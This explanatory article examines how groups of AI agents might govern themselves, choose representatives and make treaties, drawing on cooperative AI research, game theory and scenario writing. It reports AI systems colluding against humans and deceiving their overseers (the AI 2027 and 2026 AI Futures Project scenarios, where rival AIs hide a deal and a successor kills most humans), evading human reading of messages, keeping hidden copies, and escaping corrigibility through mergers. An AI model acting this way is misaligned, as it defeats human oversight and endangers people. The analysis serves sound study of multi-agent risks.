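# Governments, representatives and treaties among AI systems

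## What government, representation and treaties would mean for AI systems

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Today it usually runs on a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text and code. The agent plans, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. Companies now run many agents side by side, so researchers have begun to ask whether groups of agents might govern themselves, send representatives to bargain with other groups, and make and keep agreements.

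The terms used here for AI systems come from human politics. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "negotiate" and "collude" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like understanding or intent. "Promise", "elect" and "govern" are best read the same way.

### How groups of agents come about

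The easiest way to get a group of AI agents is to run one model many times. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context (the text and data it is working from) and behaves as a separate agent. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the work on that one problem took 2.7 million messages. Staff shared findings between groups by having the company's coding agent, Codex, pull together the most useful insights from each group, then using them in new prompts.

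Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups in mid-2026 and found that few connect their agents on purpose. Agents that work for different employees may still meet by accident, when both edit the same document, calendar or codebase. Some coding tools let one agent split a task among several worker agents. In customer service, a "router" agent may pass a query to a specialist, but often only one agent is active at a time. The consultations covered a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, so the findings may not apply to other firms or stay current.

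Other groups consist of agents that serve different people. An agent's principal is the person, organisation or group it acts for. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, 69 employees each had a Claude agent buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their principals for approval. Anthropic also ran trial versions of the market that randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The participants were volunteers from a single company, with little at stake.

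Groups can also form without anyone planning them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another and organised during a security test that OpenAI meant them to take independently.

Whether a group of AI agents needs government depends partly on whether its members want different things. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a population of agents is a society only if its members have their own objectives, live under shared rules, make their own decisions, and are numerous and interact over a long time. A software team made up of a planner, an executor and a reviewer does not meet the first condition, because all three agents serve one goal. Such a team needs coordination, but sixty-nine agents bargaining for sixty-nine people also need a way to settle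 conflicts, which government could provide. Lee and colleagues think that no existing system fully has all four properties yet.

### Three questions, and the analogy with states

Three questions about a group of AI systems need separate answers. The first is how the group governs itself, including who may do what, who settles disputes, and what happens to an agent that breaks a rule. The second is who speaks for the group, and by what right. The third is how it deals with other groups. These questions are separate because a group may have strict internal rules but nobody entitled to speak for it, while ten thousand copies of a model may have a single representative and hardly any rules. Two groups may also avoid interfering with each other for months without either rules or representatives.

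Human states have familiar answers to these questions, and most writing on the subject borrows them. The borrowing has five main parts.

A **constitution** is a set of rules that stands above a state's ordinary laws. The counterpart for AI systems is a set of rules that binds every agent in a group. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda on agents that help to run buildings and cities, defines the term strictly. The rules must be explicit, harder to amend than the rules beneath them, and binding on every agent regardless of who built it, and a mechanism separate from the agents must enforce them while the system runs. A list of rules in an agent's instructions would fail this test because it would rely entirely on the agent to comply. Others use the word more loosely. For *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), researchers asked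 AI models to write a constitution for an "AI nation" in a virtual world, with rights, obligations and red lines. One version of the task was for a world closed to humans and another was for a world open to them, and the task did not cover enforcement. *Governance by Design* (2026) borrows other parts of the state, giving agent societies legislative, judicial and administrative bodies.

**Elections** let the governed choose who decides for them. Agents can choose by voting, or by joining and leaving a representative's group. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models agents that may hand their decisions to a "centre", a representative with interests of its own. A centre and the agents that delegate to it form a constituency. A member that gets a bad deal can move to another constituency or start one. An arrangement with several centres side by side is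 polycentric.

An **ambassador** bargains for a state abroad under a mandate. The counterpart among AI systems is a representative that one group of agents has authorised to deal with another. The agents in Anthropic's marketplace already represented people, but such an ambassador would represent other agents. Its mandate would need care. Reid and colleagues note that when one agent creates another, the new agent should generally receive only some of its maker's permissions. A group could thus create an ambassador for a single negotiation, with power to settle only that matter.

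A **treaty** is an agreement between groups that usually have no higher authority to make them keep it, unlike a contract that a court or a piece of software enforces. Instead of making a treaty, two AI systems may be able to merge, replacing themselves with one system that pursues a compromise between their goals. Human governments seldom do this.

**The absence of a higher authority**, the last part, depends on where the agents operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments in which one organisation governs every agent, deployments in which several organisations accept a common framework, and open environments with no central authority, where agents must verify what they can about strangers and otherwise distrust them. Groups in open environments relate to each other roughly as states do. An agreement between two groups inside one company is closer to a contract than to a treaty,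 because the company has authority over both.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A small game illustrates why an agreement might fail with nobody to enforce it. Suppose two AI groups share a computing cluster. Each can cooperate by holding back so that both can get their work done, or defect by grabbing as much capacity as it can. They choose once, at the same time. In each cell of the table, the first number is group A's payoff and the second is group B's.

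| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test language models. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row; Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

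If B cooperates, group A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. A situation like this, in which each party does better by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate, is a social dilemma.

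An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the table, if both groups cooperate, either gains a point by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that group gains a point by switching. If both defect, a group that switches drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both groups would prefer mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that all six language models they tested always defected in single-round versions of this game and three other social dilemmas, as expected of players that care only about their own payoff.

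Suppose both groups promise to hold back, but the promises require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Every number in the table stays the same, so each group still does better by defecting. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

A commitment is a choice that binds one's later actions in a way others can rely on. If A commits to cooperate whatever B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so B defects and A gets 0. If A commits to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, use this case to show how effective a conditional commitment can be, and add that one party alone usually finds it much harder to construct than an unconditional one. A has to be able to tell what B is doing, and B has to believe that A is bound.

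A sanction, meaning a penalty for breaking the agreement, changes the payoffs directly. With a fine of *s* for defecting, a group that defects against a cooperator gets 3 − *s*, compared with 2 for cooperating, and a group that defects against a defector gets 1 − *s*, compared with 0. If the fine is above 1, each group does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The groups still need someone who can detect a breach and collect the fine.

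Dafoe and colleagues call devices of this second type soft because they change incentives, while hard devices remove options altogether, as when an invading army burns its boats. They also give a real example of commitments that interlock without a higher authority. Each US state that joins the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact agrees to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states agree to do the same.

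### Cooperative AI

The field that studies such problems is called cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company DeepMind, set out its agenda in a 2020 paper. They define it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field takes the parties' aims as given. They call getting a machine to share its owner's aims a "vertical" problem and leave it largely to alignment research, while cooperative AI deals with the "horizontal" problem between principals who want different things. They thought machine learning had neglected the horizontal problem in favour of games such as chess, Go and poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

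Their agenda has four headings. *Understanding* covers the ability to predict what others will do and what they want. Two parties may miss a joint project because one does not know that the other would prefer it. *Communication* helps the parties settle on the same outcome when several good ones are available. *Commitment* covers cases in which a deal fails even though everybody is fully informed, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Institutions* are the rules that structure how the parties interact, from unwritten norms to constitutions and governments. Among states, they include bodies such as the United Nations that link one dealing to the next. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, institutions can govern people or organisations only if they can identify them and track what they do, and the same holds for AI agents, which would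 need something like IDs.

Dafoe and colleagues also warned that parties can cooperate at the expense of outsiders, and that some of the skills that help agents cooperate are similar to those that help them coerce.

Five years later, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a long report on what can go wrong, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). It sorts the failures into three types.

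*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to reach it. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which have cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them move left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

*Conflict*, in their broad sense, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some without being worse for others. Mutual defection in the table is an example. They cite a 2024 test in which groups of language models managed a shared fishery, pasture or pollution limit, and even the best models exhausted the resource in nearly half of all cases. Those models are old now, but the point does not depend on them, because even agents that serve their principals perfectly will come into conflict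 if the principals' interests diverge.

*Collusion* is cooperation that other people have reason not to want. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two sellers, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up. A treaty between two AI groups may likewise look like peace to them and like a cartel to everyone else, so whether we should want it to hold depends on whom it harms.

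### Kinds of evidence

What anyone knows about all this comes from five kinds of work, and each can mislead in its own way.

One can reason from what AI systems are like to what government, representation and treaties would mean for them. In one example that Hammond and colleagues report, an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will choose as it does, and so cooperate without a treaty. Such reasoning can reveal a possibility that nobody had considered, but it cannot establish that actual agents would behave that way, and decision theorists disagree about whether they should.

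Mathematical theory derives what follows from exact assumptions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, for instance, prove that the threat of one member leaving keeps a representative honest only up to a certain constituency size. The proof assumes that nobody replaces the member who leaves. If someone does, the limit does not apply as stated.

A controlled experiment is the best guide to causes because it changes one rule and keeps the rest fixed. Tewolde and colleagues had the same models play the same games with and without various aids to cooperation, so they can attribute a difference in play to the aid. But such experiments are narrow. Lee and colleagues complain that market experiments with AI agents often involve only two agents and a fixed script for their dealings.

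In long-running simulations, many agents live together in an artificial world and behave in ways that no one scripted. One simulation that Lee and colleagues discuss had 10,000 agents and produced political polarisation. But its designers fixed the rules in advance and gave the agents cooperative goals, so it offers little evidence about how agents with rival interests would govern themselves.

Real use involves real stakes and principals, but observers usually control very little of it. Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, has the large number of participants and open-ended interaction that experiments lack. But Lee and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from its public record whether an agent posted something of its own accord or because its owner told it to.

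## Would AI groups need treaties at all? The arguments

Only parties that stay separate need treaties, and AI systems might not stay separate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the future of AI, made this argument on a mailing list in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008). He began with two companies that could gain by working together, and can either trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise because the people who run an organisation do not want exactly what its owners want. The merged company pays agency costs for as long as it exists.

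Two AIs have the same choice, and Dai thought that merging might suit them much better than it suits companies. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and hand it all their information and physical assets. (A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent that has one picks the option with the highest expected number.) The new AI would have no private aims, so there would be no lasting agency costs. The original AIs would have to check only once, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed compromise, which Dai considered much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Any society of AIs might therefore merge by choice into a "singleton", a single agent with no rivals.

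The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows the appeal of merging. If groups A and B replace themselves with one system that makes both moves and weights their payoffs equally, mutual cooperation scores 2, one-sided defection 1.5 and mutual defection 1. The system therefore cooperates on both sides, without relying on a promise that either group could break.

The weights matter, however. If A's payoff has weight *w*, the outcome in which A defects and B cooperates scores 3*w*. When *w* is above two-thirds, this exceeds the 2 for mutual cooperation, so the merged system would exploit B's side for A's benefit. B would do better to refuse the merger and take the 1 point from mutual defection. The groups must therefore bargain over the weights before they merge. They also need a common scale, because multiplying all of an AI's utility numbers by ten would not change its behavior but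 would make it count for ten times as much in the average.

Fixed weights cause a further problem when the parties disagree about facts. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proved that the best joint machine for two such parties must give increasing priority to whichever party predicts events better. If A puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent and B puts it at 10 per cent, both will prefer a machine that favours A if it rains and B if it stays dry. Starting from equal weights, one rainy day would leave A with nine times B's weight. A merger between AIs with different beliefs is therefore partly a bet, and one side may later regret it.

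Some minds may be unable to merge. Dai suggested that a group of them could instead rewrite themselves to share one combined utility function, if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. The process might stop when two blocs remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Those two blocs would then have much the same reasons to want a treaty as two states do.

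### Shared law or shared values

Robin Hanson, an economist, expects law to keep the peace. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he argues that people need not care much what robots want if robots get what they want mainly by trading under a law that both sides accept. He reasons that people who had to move abroad would look for a country that wanted their skills, sold things they liked cheaply and protected them from theft and violence, rather than choose one by its answers to the World Values Survey. Hanson was responding to a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed the larger point.

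Hanson compared the later period, when robots are far more capable than people, to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they depend on others to respect their property. If robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, people could live comfortably on what they owned. Hanson concluded that creating and preserving good law matters most.

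This argument works best if robots need the law for their own sake. In that case, robbing human retirees would weaken the rules that protect robots from one another. Ten years later, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai countered that AIs that can merge have no reason to keep the peace among themselves by law, let alone by the same law that protects people. Dai concluded that if AIs are likely to have this ability, trying to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile.

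Hanson's retirees could be at risk even if AIs never merge, because AIs might share a system of law that excludes people, as colonial powers did when they made agreements with one another about other people's land.

Some safety researchers hope to make AIs that are both safe and able to compete with unsafe ones. Dai also concluded that if coordination is an important advantage, a safe AI that cannot coordinate will fall behind. Dai's example was a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets a human shut it down or change how it works. Suppose it wants to merge with an AI that is not corrigible. If the successor obeys the human, the other AI has given control over its goals to someone it never agreed to obey, and if the successor does not obey, the human has lost control. Either way, one party has a strong reason to refuse the merger.

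Dai saw this as a reason for pessimism about specific safety methods. The obstacle also protects humans, though, because a corrigible AI that cannot merge with an uncontrolled one cannot escape control that way. How much would be lost without these mergers depends on how large the gains from merging are, and Dai gave no estimate.

### Copies with a common purpose

Copies of one mind might not need to merge, because they may start out with the same goals. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) examined this possibility for emulations, software that mimics a human brain closely enough to do a person's work, which nobody has built. Shulman defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

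Such a group could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, copy that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival would rather escape than be deleted, so groups of willing members would tend to win in the market. These groups would also be more dangerous in a war. If a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population, the result would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, while a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

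The group could also make its members loyal by testing copies in staged situations, inspecting their software and saving a state it trusted. Regularly resetting members to that state would prevent experience from changing their values.

Even so, Shulman did not expect treaties to disappear. Two states run by different superorganisms would still distrust each other, and an agreement to limit dangerous technology would fail without inspections. Shulman proposed inspection teams of copies from both sides, each team running inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering. Members would see the same sensor data, and each could raise the alarm independently. They could send only short, public messages, to prevent hidden codes. Regularly resetting them to a saved state would erase what they had learned about their host's defences. In this scheme, the ability to copy minds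 makes treaties easier to enforce. Shulman thought that if many superorganisms joined, they could form a global singleton.

Today's language models resemble emulations in that a company can start thousands of copies from the same file. But copies of one model don't necessarily share an aim. In Anthropic's marketplace, Claude agents haggled with one another because they worked for different people.

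In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepted that shared values help creatures coordinate, but perhaps not by much. Values tend to be more alike within one brain than across a family, and within a firm than across a nation. Hanson argued that if sharing values were easy at large scale, evolution and human organisations would probably have produced more of it. Hanson also doubted Shulman's picture of a mind's values as something like a small file that could be copied into every part of a large system. Values may not separate easily from the rest of a mind. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may also develop different values, and finding and removing these differences could take a lot of resources.

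Frequent resets can also lose specialized skills. Emulations that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to combine what they have learned in one mind. A single copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman described. An emulation could agree to the terms of its life before its creation, including an end when it could no longer pay for its computing. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and extending these rights to copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

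Hanson added that even perfectly matched values are compatible with poor coordination. In the ambulance experiment, for example, both models had the same goal.

Dai thought Hanson had underrated the effect of values. Large companies lose a lot to shirking, office politics, empire building and the red tape that is supposed to limit them. Everyone would gain if everyone stopped, but nobody can enforce an agreement to stop among people who want different things. Merged AIs would not have this problem. These examples support Dai's point about companies, but they do not show that the same costs dominate among AIs. A team of agents that serves one goal may lose more to misunderstandings and duplicated work than to selfishness.

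### Can one AI check what another wants?

Merging requires each party to know what it is agreeing to become. Critics of Dai's 2019 argument objected that an AI may have no explicit utility function to merge. Its preferences may be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down.

Dai replied that the AIs would not have to write down their preferences. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode them, then build a system that maximises a weighted average of the outputs of those parts. If an AI's preferences were too hard to separate from the rest of it, a rival with separable preferences and nearly equal intelligence could merge with others and outcompete it. Dai also expected AIs that improve themselves to adopt stable, explicit values eventually, because such values are harder for others to manipulate. AIs that did not could still negotiate to build a successor.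 The nearest human equivalent is perhaps a couple raising a child together, although parents cannot choose a child's values and usually hand over their wealth as late as possible.

The reply about competition assumes that AIs with cleanly separable goals can be nearly as capable as other AIs, and that they will find enough partners of the same kind to make merging worthwhile. Dai did not demonstrate either assumption.

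Another objection is that AIs may be harder to punish than people for breaking agreements. People have bodies and find it hard to hide from a government, but an AI that can copy itself to any computer may find it easy to break its word and disappear. This matters for mergers as well as treaties. An AI that hands its resources to a successor but keeps a hidden copy of itself with some resources of its own has not really merged.

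Dai's supporters pointed out that AIs, unlike humans, could show each other their source code as evidence of how they will behave. But an AI might mislead others by choosing which code to show. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) opens with a more basic doubt, that an AI reading another AI's code may be like one person reading another's brain scan. Code for running a neural network reveals little about what the network will do, so an AI would need much better tools for interpreting networks. Running a copy of the other AI in a test environment might not help either, since AIs would struggle to build a convincing and secure test for the same reasons humans do.

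Dai's 2008 proposal avoids part of this difficulty, because the parties inspect a system they are building together and do not have to trust code the other side provides. They still have to predict how the new system will behave once it controls everything they own.

Dai saw no reason to think that superintelligent AIs would generally be better at cheating one another than humans are, because they would also be better at detecting it. This doesn't show that AIs could trust one another more than humans can. Dai offered a further argument for that in response to Hanson, who had called the claim that AIs would be vastly better at coordination implausible on its face.

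Dai argued that evolution has tried only a small range of possible minds. AI designers, or competition among AIs, will sooner or later try a much larger range, which is bound to include minds much better than humans at coordination. Since coordination is a competitive advantage, designers will look for such minds and competition will favour them. The winners might still be poor at coordination if they had to give it up to gain something else, but Dai thought one would need a specific reason to expect this.

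A critic responded that animals avoid damaging fights by cooperating, yet aggression persists because an animal that benefits from others' cooperation without giving anything in return does even better. Dai replied that the argument concerned cooperation with a way to ensure it is mutual. The search would therefore have to find a pair of minds that can verify each other, which is harder than finding one that is inclined to cooperate. The phrase "sooner or later" also leaves open whether this will happen in the next few decades. People influence the search while they still choose which AIs to build, and they may decide against AIs that combine too easily.

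Hanson was not persuaded, and in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he again called it implausible that all AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that can match people across most intellectual work) would naturally merge into one system and so escape the checks of competition.

The disagreement is over one assumption, that an AI can easily confirm what goals another AI will pursue and that those goals will then stay fixed. If so, merging is attractive because one inspection replaces continual policing. Otherwise, it makes more sense to watch what the other party does and punish breaches, as law does. Dai's case depends on this assumption, whereas Hanson expects values to be entangled, hard to check and prone to drift. Reasoning alone can establish what follows from each possibility and expose mistakes, such as the idea that greater intelligence must by itself produce greater trust. But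 it can't establish in advance whether future minds will have goals that others can read, because that depends on how they are engineered.

### Many minds with a changeable organisation

AIs may also coordinate better by improving their organisation while remaining separate. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that whoever trains one AGI will have strong reasons to run many copies and put them in contact, so that they can share what they learn. He called the result a collective AGI. Humans are the precedent, since they gained power over chimpanzees through the accumulated culture of millions of people, and no individual's intelligence would have been enough.

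A collective needs structures and norms for working together, and Ngo argued that these contribute to its thinking. A well-designed debate, for instance, makes it easier to find out which claim is right. A collective AGI could redesign its structures and norms to improve the flow of information. The parts of a single AGI fit together more rigidly, because one training process shaped them all. That probably makes them more efficient, but also harder to rearrange. People have likewise found it much easier to improve the way they work together than to improve their brains.

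Members of such a collective may have different goals. Ngo assumed that developers would train them as individuals, and that they would cooperate only as far as it suited each of them. A collective might then pursue goals less single-mindedly than one AGI of equal ability. But competition among its members might also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, as competition among companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Retraining the group would be difficult too, because it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a joint result.

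If Ngo is right, AIs could gain much of what Dai expected from merging without agreeing on a single set of goals. They would still need rules, and someone would have to decide how to change them. Separate members would also have to send each other messages, which people may be able to read. Ngo suggested that limiting communication could make a collective easier to understand. But agents with little bandwidth might compress their messages, and well-compressed text looks like noise to anyone without the key.

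Whether there will be one AI or many matters beyond this dispute. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge contrasted a world in which one AI takes over with "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete in some sort of equilibrium. Millidge thought people had explored the second world far less. Ngo's collective could exist in either world, as the single dominant power or as one of many.

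### Rival AIs that make a deal

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes in detail how rival AIs might come to an agreement. In one of its two endings, the race between the United States and China continues, and the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, have goals that differ from each other's and that their makers did not intend. In 2028 the two AIs agree to support one another against humans, and each helps its country build up its weapons. In 2029 they propose a peace deal under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly promote the flourishing of both nations. Consensus-1's real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, and it kills nearly all humans in 2030.

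This is close to the merger Dai described in 2008, with more detail about the handover. *AI 2027* makes it conditional on solving the alignment problem. Anyone who could reliably make a superintelligence follow a company's specification could also make it follow a treaty. Each side then replaces its old AI step by step while the other side watches. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it must fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its rival's. Once most of the infrastructure has changed over, the new AIs will look for hidden data centres that still run the old ones.

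This responds to the objection about hidden copies, but the protection is weakest at the start. A side that cheats when only 1 per cent of its machines have changed over would have to fight very little of its own infrastructure. The scheme also works only if each side can see what is really running on the other's chips.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by the same group, the AI Futures Project, treats the problem of trust more fully. An American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then joins forces with China's Deep-1 in something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of instances of both working throughout one company. Each keeps its own goals, and would do best to cooperate while this was useful and then defect as soon as it could seize power alone. They keep cooperating because neither ever gets into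 that position.

That arrangement is not enough when the two have to deal with Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States. Elara-3 may soon be strong enough to defeat them, but they have weapons they could use before then. The three AIs agree to divide outer space, with 50 per cent going to Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, and 25 per cent each to Agent-4 and Elara-3. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 is more averse to war and to the risk of losing everything. The scenario illustrates a drawback of caring about human lives, since a rival that cares less can use the threat of war to get a better bargain.

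In this version the AIs continue to exist after the agreement, and they build Consensus-1 to enforce it. The AI Futures Project compares Consensus-1 to a government that people submit to so that their neighbours cannot steal from them. Consensus-1 needs special chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the countries enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the servers then let auditors confirm that nobody is using the servers to train AI, so the countries lift the limits on connections. The AIs are still not entirely sure that Consensus-1 has the goals they intended.

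If such an enforcer worked, the terms of the first deal might last a very long time. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of a paper on lasting change, lists institutions enforced by AGI among several developments that could have extremely persistent effects. The paper describes them as fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, but without much confidence that they will happen.

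The two scenarios should not count as separate evidence that rival AIs would build an enforcer, because the 2026 scenario took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Its author first tried two other endings, one without any such system and one in which it served many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author could not tell whether the cause was a fact about the world or a lack of imagination. The AI Futures Project also notes that the deal could plausibly have collapsed into world war, and that the author chose the branch in which it holds partly because that branch was easier to model.

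In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but the other AIs do not tell the countries they work with. Those countries' leaders sign what they believe is an arms-control treaty, and they cannot check what Consensus-1 will enforce.

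## What game theory says about agreements and bargaining between AI systems

Two AI groups that stay separate will sometimes want the same data centre, the same budget or control of the same network. They could fight over it, for instance by sabotaging each other's servers, or they could make a deal. The best-known theory of why rational parties fight comes from the study of war between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) begins with the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war harms both sides and both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division it would end in.

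Fearon's example is a dispute over $100. Either side can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all the money. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the prize. A gains from any deal that gives it a share above *p* − *a*, and B gains from any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Fearon calls the shares between these limits the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so making one side stronger moves the range but doesn't close it. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the parties can divide the prize.

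Dai gave an example of a more lopsided war in a debate about whether AIs would coordinate well. Country A would beat country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. Suppose the prize is worth $10 trillion. War is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = $8 trillion to A and 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to B, so both would do better than by fighting if they agreed to any split that gives A between $8 trillion and $10 trillion.

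Now suppose that the prize cannot be divided. The countries could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting, with A taking the prize on nine of the ten faces, and save the cost of the war. But if A loses the roll, it will want to attack anyway, since war is still worth $8 trillion to it and it otherwise gets nothing. B then keeps the prize only if it wins both the roll and the war, so its chance of losing everything rises from 0.9 to 0.99. With these numbers, B's savings on war costs only just make up for the extra risk, and B will refuse the die if it cares more about survival than money. Dai also considered a deal in which B surrenders in return for compensation, but A can take the compensation back once it rules B.

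Fearon gave three reasons why parties may fail to reach a deal even when one exists. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit themselves to the deal, or the prize may be indivisible. Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing reason, because parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. But drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result, so in Dai's example an indivisible prize becomes a commitment problem.

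### Secrets and broken promises

Suppose each side in the $100 dispute is certain that it would win. Each then values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Fearon argued that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so they can disagree this much only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. Both would gain by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal. If A asked for less whenever B claimed to be ready to fight, B would always claim it, and A would learn nothing.

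Some advantages also disappear once a party reveals them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate without revealing how it planned to win. An AI group that has found a flaw in a rival's software would be in the same position, because the rival could fix the flaw as soon as it saw proof. A party can make its claims more believable by doing something a weaker party would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, but such actions are convincing largely because they raise the risk of war.

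In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this model to conflict between AI and people, and expects such failures to be especially likely there. People find AI capabilities hard to measure and AI systems hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. AIs could also have trouble measuring each other's capabilities and interpreting each other, but AIs of similar design might differ less in how they analyse information.

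Parties that know everything about each other can still fail to make a deal if one of them would gain by breaking it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game does not help, because the victim cannot retaliate.

This problem is worse when striking first gives a larger advantage. If whoever attacks first in the $100 dispute wins with probability 0.75, a surprise attack is worth 0.75 × 100 − 20 = $55. Each side then needs at least $55 to accept peace, and together they need $110, which is more than the amount in dispute. Both would still prefer a 50–50 split to a war in which they attack at the same moment, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages between states were often large enough to rule out every stable deal,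 and thought that they more often made other problems worse. It is not known whether attacks on software favour the attacker more than attacks with armies do, and the answer matters a great deal for treaties between AI groups.

Changes in strength cause a similar problem. Suppose a prize pays $1 trillion a year, and each side values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth $10 trillion. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but with probability only 0.2 from next year on, and war would cost B $1 trillion.

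- If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = $6 trillion.
- If B waits, the most that A can give it this year is the whole year's $1 trillion. Next year A will offer B only what B could get by fighting at its worse odds, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = $1 trillion, or $0.9 trillion in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most $1.9 trillion.

B attacks, although a long-term deal would be better for both sides, because A cannot commit to being generous once it is strong. Fearon points out that B may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-1 are in B's position when Elara-3 is about to overtake them. AI systems can improve greatly within months, so AI groups may face this problem more often than states do. Fearon notes that a rising party can sometimes prevent the attack by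 giving away part of what makes it stronger.

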